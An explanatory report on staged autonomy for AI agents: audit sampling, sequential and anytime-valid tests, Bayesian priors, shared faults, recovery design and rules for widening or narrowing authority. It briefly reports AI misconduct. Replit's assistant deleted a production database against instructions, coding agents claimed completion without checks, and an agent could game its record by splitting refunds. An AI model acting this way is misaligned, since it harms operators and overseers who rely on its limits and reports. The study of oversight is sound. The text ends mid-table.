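Asking staff how carefully they check is no substitute for measuring their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

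### Letting the agent act on a small share

In a staged release, the shop might let the agent pay a random tenth of its proposed refunds, about 88 a day, without approval. If staff picked the simple cases instead, the manager would learn little about the others. Random selection also creates a comparison group, so the manager can see whether customers write back or dispute charges more often when nobody reviews the refund.

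The payments average $50 each, so the shop could lose at most about $4,400 a day if every one were wrong. A ten-day trial would break even at the 2% limit. If 4% of payments were wrong, the trial would cost the shop $883 more than perfect reviews.

A trial in which only a tenth of tickets go unreviewed will not reveal some problems. If a customer finds a phrase that fools the agent, it works only when the ticket falls in that tenth, so the trick may seem unreliable and not spread. After a full release, it would work every time. A ten-day trial will also miss errors that surface at the end of the quarter.

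T-Tech's deployment provides the closest published comparison of results with and without approval. The company first recorded how operators worked, then had the agent suggest actions for them to accept or correct. Next, the agent carried out steps that a second model judged safe, but an operator still confirmed the end of each session. Finally, T-Tech removed that confirmation for some customers. In a seven-day randomised test with about 17,000 customers in each group, this cut operators' active time from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds per customer, a drop of 20%, although Borovkov and colleagues report 25%.

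Evaluators who did not know how each chat had been handled scored its correctness from 0 to 100, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against a large drop in quality, but weaker evidence against a small one. If the evaluators scored 400 chats a day from each group, and scores varied as much as the company assumed in its planning, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points, so the test could miss a 1.5-point drop. A drop of that size could mean that 1.5% of customers got a completely wrong outcome, which is close to the shop's whole allowance for refunds. T-Tech also kept human approval for riskier steps, so the test doesn't show what would happen if that approval were removed.

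Utah has planned a similar progression for prescriptions. An AI agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Doctronic must report the physicians' decisions to the state every month during the first phase, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

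Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians were Doctronic's own, and the state has begun an independent review. The 9% they disagreed with may include harmless differences of judgment as well as dangerous renewals. Even if the first 250 patients had produced no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2%. The pilot was also still in its first phase, so it had no results for renewals made without physician approval.

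There is little published evidence of this kind beyond these cases and Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Organisations that rely on human evaluation could lose their main measure of errors if people stopped checking the work.

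### What disappears when approval ends

While staff approve refunds, each justified rejection reveals an error. When the agent pays without approval, the shop learns of an error only if someone notices and reports it. A customer owed $38 will write in if they receive $20, but probably won't if they receive $83. Complaints therefore undercount the mistakes that cost the shop money, and a month with few complaints may only mean that the errors favoured customers.

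Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined how failures change as people become less involved. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. They then labelled each incident "low autonomy" if a person had been involved at each of the agent's contributions, or "high autonomy" if the agent had taken the lead.

In 152 incidents, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. These made up 25% of all incidents at low autonomy (114) and 16% at high autonomy (38). Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is, and that failures nobody noticed rarely enter it. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that errors go unnoticed less often at high autonomy.

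Their more useful finding is that the failures differed by level of autonomy. At low autonomy, the error was usually in finished work that someone could still check. Deloitte, for example, gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report containing fabricated references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the agent or its users could build on the error before anyone saw it. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

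Even when people could see a failure, it was often too late to stop it. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those occurred at high autonomy. An activity log would not have helped much in these cases, because it would have recorded the damage as it happened.

### Auditing 500 of 10,000 refunds

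The manager can recover some of the lost information by having an auditor check a random sample of the refunds the agent paid on its own. Suppose the agent has paid 10,000 of these, about 11 days' worth. She draws 5% of them after the payments have gone out, so the agent could not have told from a case that it would be checked. The auditor examines these 500 refunds and finds two errors.

Each audited refund represents 20 refunds, so the best estimate is 40 errors in total, or 0.4%. The 95% interval runs from about 6 errors to about 140. At $50 per error, the shop has lost between $300 and $7,000, most likely around $2,000. To decide on the agent's authority, she needs only an upper bound on the error rate, which is about 1.25%. That is below the 2% limit, so the agent can keep paying refunds alone.

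If each check takes six minutes, the audit costs $1,500, compared with $10,000 for approving every refund. To halve the interval's width, she would need to audit about four times as many refunds. A cheaper improvement is to sample large refunds more heavily, for example by checking a quarter of those over $200 and 3% of the rest. Each error found among the large refunds then represents 4 errors, and each one found among the rest represents about 33.

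The sample has to be random within each group. Many companies check only the cases that an automatic monitor flags, which helps them find errors but is a poor way to estimate how many there are. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them, which it calculates is at most about one in a million of all records. Reading those 50 can't show how many problems the monitors missed. Reviewing a few hundred unflagged records chosen at random would at least put an upper bound on that number.

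Auditors miss errors too. If the shop's auditor catches only half of them, the two she found suggest a total of about 80, and the upper bound rises to 2.5%, above the limit. The manager should therefore plant some known errors among the 500 as well, to measure what share she catches.

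## What if the worst error is rare and cannot be undone?

The shop deletes 2,000 accounts a year, so it would need 30 years of correct deletions to show that its agent stays within the limit of 1 error in 20,000. Checking all 60,000 deletions at $1 each would cost $60,000, and for the same money staff could approve every deletion for those 30 years.

Other numbers would not help much. With a perfect reviewer, the limit is r/L, where r is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a wrong action. An error-free test needs about 3 divided by that limit, or 3L/r, cases. If checking a case costs as much as reviewing it, the evidence costs about 3L, whatever r is. For refunds, that is $150, which the shop would recover on the first day without reviews. For deletions, only reducing L would make the evidence affordable.

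### Why testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

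Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years to appear, and one failure is barely enough to estimate a rate.

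Testers can repair each fault they find, but later repairs tend to improve reliability less, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. The remaining faults take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run for a long time before anyone can trust it as much as the old one.

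Self-driving cars present the same problem. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. This is the shop's calculation for error-free tests, with p set to 1.09 in 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Crashes and injuries are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test those rates.

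A support agent can be tested faster than a car, since a computer could run 60,000 simulated deletions overnight. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very low failure rates for a slow system if they can test it much faster than it normally runs. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that when simulated tests become easy to run, the main doubts are whether the simulation is right and whether it judges the results correctly. These doubts also apply to the shop's fixtures, however many it runs.

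### An even chance of an equally long run

Littlewood and Strigini also considered what an observer should expect after a long run without failures. Suppose she knows almost nothing about the failure rate beforehand, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing. In their model, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so after a year of 2,000 correct deletions, the manager would have only an even chance of another year without an error. To have a 95% chance, she would need 38,000 correct deletions, which would take 19 years at the same rate.

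An error-free record justifies more confidence about a short period than a long one. After 2,000 correct deletions, there is about a 95% chance that the next 100 will also be correct. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), aircraft certification can use this, because a new aircraft type initially needs only enough evidence to support, say, six months of flights by a small fleet. If those go well, they help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. The argument also relies on evidence from how the software was developed, because the test flights alone would be too few.

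The shop cannot justify unreviewed deletions this way, even for the next 100. Reviewing all 100 would cost $100. Without review, there is a 5% chance of at least one error, and each error costs $20,000, so the expected loss is about $950.

The numbers could change if the manager isn't completely ignorant or if ignorance is represented differently. Littlewood and Strigini accept that these details are debatable, but not that they could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. She would essentially have to believe that before the test began.

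### What prior evidence can buy

Conservative Bayesian inference lets people use earlier evidence without claiming to know more than they do. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned to each possible error rate before the tests. Few people could justify a complete prior, and if the tests produce no errors, the result depends heavily on the parts they couldn't justify.

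Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor for a more limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some ambitious target. Many priors are compatible with this, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the tests. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence, ε the target, and p the less ambitious limit she wants to establish. After n tests without an error, her confidence that the true rate is within p is at least:

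θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula compares the possibility that the rate is exactly at the target with the possibility that it is just over the limit. Each error-free test makes the second possibility less probable relative to the first.

If an assessor starts out 90% confident that autonomous cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, she needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. If she starts out 10% confident, she needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million.

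The table applies the formula to account deletions. The target is 1 error in 2 million, and the limit is 1 in 20,000.

| Confidence in the target before testing | Correct deletions needed for 95% confidence in the limit | Time at 2,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 104,000 | 52 years |
| 50% | about 59,000 | 30 years |
| 80% | about 31,000 | 16 years |
| 90% | about 15,000 | 7.5 years |
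| 95% | 0 | None |

The last row shows the main objection to the method. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no tests, because she has already assumed what she wanted to show. One who starts out 90% confident needs 15,000.

The method at least makes the assumption explicit, so the manager can ask what justifies the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after extensive use. Such a record would be hard to find for agents that delete accounts. A few past successes wouldn't justify 90% either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from ignorance, n successful projects out of n give an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Eight successes would give 90%, but each would have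 to be an agent that had met the target of 1 error in 2 million, which nobody could have shown.

A simple safeguard that engineers can verify separately is a better source of confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a system that brings a car to a safe stop. The shop's equivalent might be a few lines of ordinary code that block the deletion of any account with an open order. The shop could be very confident in that rule, but only for the errors it covers.

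The evidence can also become outdated before the tests are finished, since few developers will keep the same model for 7.5 years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to use the same version of the software that the reliability claim covers. Some evidence may still carry over when the operating conditions change. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80% confidence that an autonomous vehicle meets its target. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new, less hazardous setting, her confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9%, but more of them would add little, because her prior assumptions limit how confident they can make her.

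Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the testing needed for a modest limit, especially if the shop has a good safeguard. For immediate deletions, the shop can't do enough testing, so the method would depend on a prior belief that the shop can't justify.

### When many copies fail together

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that errors are independent. But if the shop runs a separate copy of the agent on each ticket, all the copies have the same model, instructions and tools, so if one misinterprets a message, the others will probably misinterpret similar ones. Suppose a newsletter tells readers to reply "REMOVE" if they no longer want it. Two hundred customers reply, and the copies delete all 200 accounts instead of taking the customers off the mailing list.

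Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a newsletter like that, and the agent makes no other mistakes. On average, it wrongly deletes two accounts a year, an error rate of about 0.1%, which is 20 times the limit. Yet it has a 74% chance of making no errors in 30 years. The manager's test should pass an agent whose error rate is above the limit at most 5% of the time, but it would probably pass this one.

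Shared faults also weaken a second check by another AI system. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's proposed deletions is wrong, and a checker misses 1 in 100 of those errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, only 1 proposed deletion in 100,000 will be wrong and still get through. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may misread the same messages and catch almost none of the errors, leaving the rate close to 1 in 1,000.

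Using separately built systems helps less than one might expect, because their errors may not be independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, each of which is wrong once in a million runs. At one run a second, the chance that two are wrong together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if their errors are independent. If the errors aren't independent, the chance could be as high as about 1%. The team could check for independence by counting how often the programs fail together, but such failures might be so rare that measuring their rate would again take an impractical number of tests.

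Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Far more of the errors coincided than if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the developers work entirely separately, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose 1% of customers' messages are ambiguous, and two separately built checkers each misread a tenth of those and none of the others. Each has an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000. Both will be wrong on about 1 message in 10,000, even if their errors are independent within the ambiguous group. Multiplying their overall error rates would give 1 in a million.

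### Lowering the loss

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant had to be safer than that, they needed separate protection. The shop could use several kinds of protection:

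| Measure | How the shop could use it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed execution | Hold refunds until 6 p.m., so staff can cancel them | Nobody may look before 6 p.m. |
| Recoverable deletion | Deactivate accounts at once, but erase them after 30 days | The customer may not notice, or the restoration may fail |
| Spending cap | Limit total refunds per order and per day | Errors below the cap still go through |
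| Hourly limit | Stop after three deletions in an hour and alert an employee | Slow, scattered errors won't trigger it |
| Independent check | Ask the customer to confirm through a link before deletion | Some people click without reading |

The spending cap and the hourly limit are most useful against shared faults. At an average of $20,000 each, the 200 deletions caused by the newsletter would cost $4 million. With a limit of three an hour, the loss would be $60,000, provided the agent cannot resume until an employee has found the cause. The shop normally deletes only five or six accounts a day, so the limit would rarely delay a legitimate request. But neither measure reduces the cost of a single wrong deletion, so neither changes the acceptable error rate for isolated mistakes.

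The confirmation link makes wrong deletions less frequent, but each one still does as much damage. It is a better second check than another model reading the same ticket, because the customer knows what she meant. If 1 in 50 customers who didn't ask for a deletion confirms it anyway, the link will block 49 of every 50 deletions the agent proposes by mistake.

Making deletion recoverable does the most to reduce the cost of an isolated error. Suppose restoring a wrongly deactivated account costs $20, and failing to restore it in time costs the full $20,000. The average loss then depends on the share of these accounts that staff restore in time.

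| Share restored within 30 days | Average loss per error | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (immediate erasure) | $20,000 | 0.005% | about 60,000 |
| 95% | about $1,020 | about 0.1% | about 3,050 |
| 99.6% | $100 | 1% | about 300 |

If staff can restore 99.6% of these accounts, the limit rises 200-fold, and the shop could collect enough real deletions in about eight weeks to test the agent. At $1 per check, the test would cost $300 instead of $60,000.

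However, a higher limit also allows more errors, which could cancel out some of the protection. An agent with a 1% error rate would wrongly deactivate 20 of the 2,000 accounts each year. Staff would fail to restore an average of 0.08 of them a year, or about one every 12 years. If 1 in 100 of the unrestored accounts belonged to the wholesale customer with the $1.9 million claim, the yearly chance of that claim would be 1 in 1,250, the same as for an agent with a 0.004% error rate and no recovery period. The simplest solution is to treat wholesale accounts as a separate action class and keep requiring approval to delete them, which would add very little work.

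Some actions have no recovery period. For example, the agent can't retrieve an email once a customer has read it. If the shop can neither reduce the loss nor establish the error rate, it can keep requiring approval, or its owners can choose to accept an unmeasured risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that a decision to accept less stringent requirements should be based on what risk is acceptable, without claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

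### Testing the recovery

The $100 loss depends on staff restoring 99.6% of wrongly deactivated accounts, so the shop has to test that rate too. If the true rate is 95%, an agent with a 1% error rate would cost about $10.20 per deletion, while a review costs $1. Over a year, the shop would lose about $20,400 to save $2,000 in reviews.

To show with 95% confidence that recovery fails less than 0.4% of the time, the shop needs 748 trials without a failure, more than twice as many as it needs for the agent. A script can do most of the technical work by deactivating copies of varied real accounts, restoring them near the end of the 30 days, and checking that the orders, store credit and saved addresses have all returned. The copies should include old and unusually large accounts. The shop should also try restoring 200 accounts at once, because a shared fault could require that, and repeat the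 tests whenever it changes the database.

The agent must also be unable to erase the backups. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If the shop's agent can erase the backups as well as the accounts, one mistake could destroy both. Its login should let it deactivate accounts but not erase them or shorten the waiting period.

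It is harder to test whether anyone will notice a wrong deactivation in time. A script has a list of accounts to restore, but a customer who shops only before Christmas may not notice for months that her account was deactivated in March. The shop could email her immediately with a button that restores the account, and send a reminder a week before erasure. To test this, it could deactivate the accounts of several hundred volunteers at unannounced times and count how many respond. Volunteers are probably more attentive than ordinary customers, so the share of ordinary customers who respond will probably be lower. If too few respond, the shop can extend the waiting period before erasure for customers who have not opened either email.

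## By what rule should authority be widened and taken back?

The support manager will want to look at the evidence about the agent as each case comes in. But the test for refunds, 149 cases without an error, is reliable only if she sets the number of cases beforehand and judges the result once.

### Checking until the numbers look good

Suppose the agent gets exactly 2% of refunds wrong. A sound test should pass it at most 5% of the time. The manager recalculates the upper bound on the agent's error rate after every refund and plans to drop the approval step as soon as the bound falls to 2%. That happens after 149 refunds if there have been no errors, 236 if there has been one, 313 if there have been two, and 386 if there have been three.

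Each of these points gives the agent another chance to pass, so the probability that it has passed rises from 4.9% by 149 cases to 7.5% by 236, 9.3% by 313 and 10.7% by 386. If the manager kept testing indefinitely, the agent would be certain to pass eventually, because it would have a lucky enough run. Each upper bound she calculated would be correct if she had fixed the number of cases in advance, but not if she chose it after seeing the results.

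### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for evidence that arrives in sequence. The manager decides in advance that the agent should not pay refunds alone if its error rate is 2%, and that she would be glad to let it if the rate is 0.5%. After each refund, she updates a ratio that shows how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 0.5% error rate than at 2%.

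The ratio starts at 1. A correct refund multiplies it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, because correct refunds are slightly more likely from the better agent. An error multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. If she accepts a 5% risk of each kind of wrong decision, she drops the approval step when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and concludes that the agent is not good enough when it falls to 1/19. Between those values, she keeps approving refunds and counting.

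With no errors, the number of cases needed is ln(19) / ln(0.995/0.98), which rounds up to 194. Each error raises the number of correct cases needed by ln(4) / ln(0.995/0.98), or about 91.

| Errors so far | Correct refunds needed to drop approval | Agent fails if it has this many correct refunds or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 286 | – |
| 2 | 377 | – |
| 3 | 468 | 79 |
| 4 | 559 | 171 |

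Three errors among the first 82 refunds would end Wald's test. The smallest fixed-size test with the same two risks needs 523 cases and allows five errors. Wald's test needs about 340 cases on average for an agent with a 0.5% error rate, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

An agent whose true error rate is between the two rates may pass or fail. At 1%, it would pass about six times in ten, which is acceptable here because 1% is still within the shop's limit. Wald's test also assumes that cases are independent and that somebody knows the right answer to each one, so it doesn't correct for inattentive reviewers.

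### Tests that allow constant checking

A small change gives the manager a test that stays valid no matter how often she checks the results or when she stops. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid, and they are easier to understand as bets.

The manager starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is 2% or more. As in Wald's test, each correct refund multiplies her money by about 1.015 and each error leaves her with a quarter of it. At an error rate of exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, so the bet is fair. At higher error rates she loses on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the manager reaches $20, she can reject the claim with 95% confidence, even if she checked every hour and had no planned finishing date.

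Without errors, she reaches $20 after 198 refunds. She could get there in 149 by betting that the agent never makes a mistake, which multiplies her money by 1/0.98 with each correct refund, but a single error would then leave her with nothing to bet. The slower bet takes 49 more refunds but lets her recover from an error. She may change her bet as she goes, as long as she sets it before seeing the next case.

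### A rule based on correction rates

Besides testing an agent, an organisation needs a procedure for who acts on the result and what happens when the result changes. In the Digital Apprentice framework, Weber and Taneja propose a procedure that applies to each skill separately. The agent first only observes, then drafts in isolation, then drafts for a person to approve, and finally acts alone.

After the observation stage, each promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a window of consecutive cases that a person had to correct. This rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must also score above a threshold. Finally, a person must authorise the promotion on the record.

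Requiring improvement can hold back an agent that already performs well. Suppose staff corrected none of the agent's last 50 refunds and none in the window of 50 three windows earlier. The correction rate was 0% both times, so it has not improved and the agent does not qualify. A steady agent with a 0.5% error rate would show an improvement in only about 18% of such comparisons, while a steady agent with a 10% error rate would show one in about 43%, because its results fluctuate more. The fixed limit should normally stop the worse agent, but the improvement condition holds back the better one for no good reason. It would make more sense to require only that the correction rate has not clearly risen.

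Weber and Taneja leave the window size open, and a small window provides little evidence. Twenty refunds without a correction are compatible with an error rate of up to 13.9%. Each new window also gives the agent another chance to qualify. Suppose it gets 4% of refunds wrong, staff catch every error, and the limit allows no corrections in a window of 50. It would still meet both correction-rate conditions at least once in ten checks about 73% of the time. The person who authorises the promotion could prevent this by looking at the whole record, for which the betting test would be a better guide than the latest window.

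The agent automatically loses a level when its correction rate rises above a second limit or its inputs look too unfamiliar, and it must then meet all the promotion conditions again. But once an agent acts alone, people step in only for exceptions, so few errors lead to a correction. The correction rate would fall even if the agent got worse. For demotion to work, the shop would have to calculate the rate from a random audit.

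Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each part and a language model as judge, and it did not test promotion or demotion. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step dropped to 0.770. A demotion rule based only on the average could easily have missed that drop.

### Evidence that no longer applies

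Shajari uses the distinction between valid and applicable evidence in an authorisation system called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA). A person first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Only evidence that is both valid and applicable can then support a claim such as "the agent's refund decisions are reliable". A written policy turns the supported claims into limits that cannot exceed the ceiling.

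In the shop, the manager might set a refund ceiling of $100. The policy could allow $50 while a recent test of the current model supports it, and $20 when the evidence covers only part of the current traffic. If a new model replaced the old one, the test results would still be accurate for the old model, but they would no longer justify the $50 limit.

Shajari tested ACCA on a simulated trading agent with a ceiling of $30,000 per order. While market conditions resembled those in its evaluation, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When conditions became unfamiliar, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose orders in a practice account. It regained its authority when familiar conditions returned. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a $5,000 limit, so the difference between the two limits came from the people who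 wrote the policies.

ACCA also deals with stale approvals. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number, and each approved action carries the number current at the time of approval. In one test, an order approved under version 1 reached the software gateway after version 2 had taken effect, and the gateway rejected it before it got to the simulated broker. The shop would need something similar if it held refunds until 6 p.m. Suppose the agent clears a $45 refund at 10 a.m., and at noon the manager lowers the limit to $20 because of a courier strike. Unless the software checks again at 6 p.m., it will pay a refund that the agent is no longer authorized to make.

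These tests checked whether the software followed its rules in a single simulated domain. They showed authority shrinking and recovering, but did not test a gradual increase from a low starting point. The gateway also cannot stop an order that has already been sent to the broker. ACCA responds only to changes that it can observe and that somebody has linked to the evidence. In the trading test, it rightly ignored a change to a dashboard's colour theme, but it would also have ignored a relevant change that somebody had forgotten to link.

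### Why a good record should not raise the ceiling

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes an even firmer ceiling on the agent's authority. Only a new grant from the user can raise it, whatever the evidence about the agent's competence or track record. Below the ceiling, evidence can move the agent's authority up or down.

An agent may be able to manufacture its own evidence. If the shop's agent needed 198 correct refunds to qualify for a higher limit, it could get there faster by splitting simple $30 refunds into payments of $1. A customer could do something similar by making many small, honest claims before a large dishonest one. Requiring evidence helps prevent accidents with an agent that is not yet reliable, but it is weak protection against anyone who can produce qualifying cases at will. The ceiling still limits the loss, so the manager should set it at what the shop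 could afford to lose if the record turned out to be worthless.

### Checking the agent's claims

An agent can also build a good record by reporting success that nobody has checked. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examines 45 coding sessions by one developer and estimates that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim of completion.

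One proposal has five levels of authority, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended, and each level requires more evidence than the last. To hand back edits without approval of each step, an agent must support every claim of completion with evidence or flag it as unverified. To run several sessions that build on each other's work, it must have evidence for at least 95% of its claims of completion. In the recorded sessions, 42.2% of these claims had evidence. Merging and deploying unattended also requires signed records of where each change came from, tests with known answers, and automatic loss of authority if results get worse.

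The evidence needs work before anyone relies on these thresholds. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. The measured share of unverified episodes also ranged from 25.1% to 42.1% before correction, depending on which of four versions of the classifier Khan and K S used. An agent could therefore gain or lose authority because someone improved the classifier. For refunds, the shop can more simply check the payment provider's record to see whether the agent made the payment it claimed.

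The three fullest proposals differ mainly in what they count as evidence:

| Proposal | What permits more authority | What removes it | What researchers have tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate, a quality check where available, and a person's authorisation | Too many corrections or unfamiliar inputs | Quality scores in a small pilot, without any promotions |
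| Shajari | Valid and applicable evidence, under a written policy and a person's ceiling | Evidence that stops being valid or applicable | Narrowing and recovery in simulated trading |
| Khan and K S | Independent proof of completed work, with stricter requirements at each level | Worse results in repeated tests or live use | Measurements from one developer's sessions, without enforcing the levels |

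None of them provides evidence that organisations following its rule had fewer harmful errors than those that did not. They are useful as designs, but their thresholds have had little field testing.

### Should authority shrink faster than it grows?

Weber and Taneja make demotion automatic but require a person for promotion. This asymmetry makes sense because unnecessary approval at worst adds reviews and delays, while an agent that wrongly acts alone can repeat an expensive mistake many times. Bringing back approval also gives staff more information, because they see every proposal again. And software can lower a limit at 3 a.m., when nobody is available to judge whether the alarm is real.

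But false alarms from a fast trigger can create a lot of needless approval work. Suppose the shop audits 5% of the refunds its agent pays without approval, or about 44 a day, and restores approval for all refunds if it finds too many errors in a batch of 100. The table compares four triggers, assuming that the auditor catches every error.

| Errors in 100 that restore approval | False alarms a year if the error rate is still 0.5% | Chance of an alarm in one batch if the rate has risen to 4% |
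| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | 98% |
| 2 | 14 or 15 | 91% |
| 3 | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | About 1 every 4 years | 57% |

If each alarm brought back approvals for two weeks, a shop that used the one-error trigger would let an acceptable agent issue refunds without approval less than a third of the time. Reviewing all refunds costs $883 a day and, at a 0.5% error rate, would prevent about $221 in losses a day, so each false alarm would waste about $9,300 over the two weeks.

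The benefit of the faster trigger is much smaller. At a 4% error rate, letting the agent act alone costs $883 a day more than perfect review. The one-error trigger would detect the change after about 2.3 days on average and the three-error trigger after about 3 days, so responding faster would save less than $600 each time the agent really got worse. For refunds, the three-error trigger is clearly better.

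For account deletions, one error is still enough reason to restore approval. If the error was a false alarm, two weeks of unnecessary reviews would cost about $77. If the agent's error rate had risen to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from immediate, irreversible deletion would be about $110 a day. "Narrow fast" is therefore good advice for action classes where reviews are cheap compared with the possible loss, but not for every class.

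Restoring approval can also be impractical, because reviewing 883 refunds at two minutes each takes more than 29 hours of work a day. If the manager has moved her staff to other jobs, an automatic trigger could create an unmanageable backlog or lead to careless reviews. Someone could also set off the trigger deliberately by sending in strange tickets to disrupt the shop. The manager could reduce these risks by restoring approval only for the affected kind of refund, or by lowering the limit from $50 to $20 while someone investigates.

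Closer monitoring can justify restoring some authority even if the agent's error rate is unchanged, because people can stop a mistake sooner. If the agent has exceeded its authorised scope, the manager has particularly good reason to withhold authority, because most safeguards in a staged release depend on the agent respecting its limits or on software it cannot get around.

### When errors come in clusters

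The audit triggers above treat errors as independent, but one mistake can make the next more likely. An agent that misreads a customer's order history may write a false statement in the ticket, then rely on it an hour later. Two errors in an hour would then be a stronger warning than two in a month.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use a Hawkes process, a model originally developed for events that set off further events. In its simplest form, the expected rate of incidents at time t is:

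λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the normal rate, and tᵢ is the time of each past incident. Every incident raises the expected rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. Suppose the shop normally finds 0.2 errors a day, and each error raises the expected rate by 0.5 a day, an increase that halves every day. Just after two errors in quick succession, the expected rate is 1.2 a day. After three days without another error, it is about 0.33. The full model distinguishes false beliefs about the situation from wrong actions, and either kind of error can make the other more likely.

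Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict new ones. They fitted a model to coding sessions from five software projects and tested it on 78 other sessions containing 52 incidents. It predicted the timing of incidents better than a model without incident history, assigning roughly 20% more probability per incident (90% interval about 6% to 40%). A second dataset of 950 agent runs also showed a gain. This is modest evidence that errors cluster, and the researchers call it exploratory. They labelled the coding incidents provisionally and had tried other versions of the model before the final test.

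They then used simulation to study when a person should take over. Their controller weighs the value of the work against the costs of human time, checking, instability and each handover. It also chooses how urgently to switch, so control may not change hands at once. On the overall score, where values closer to zero are better, the results were:

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with a person in control |
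| --- | --- | --- |
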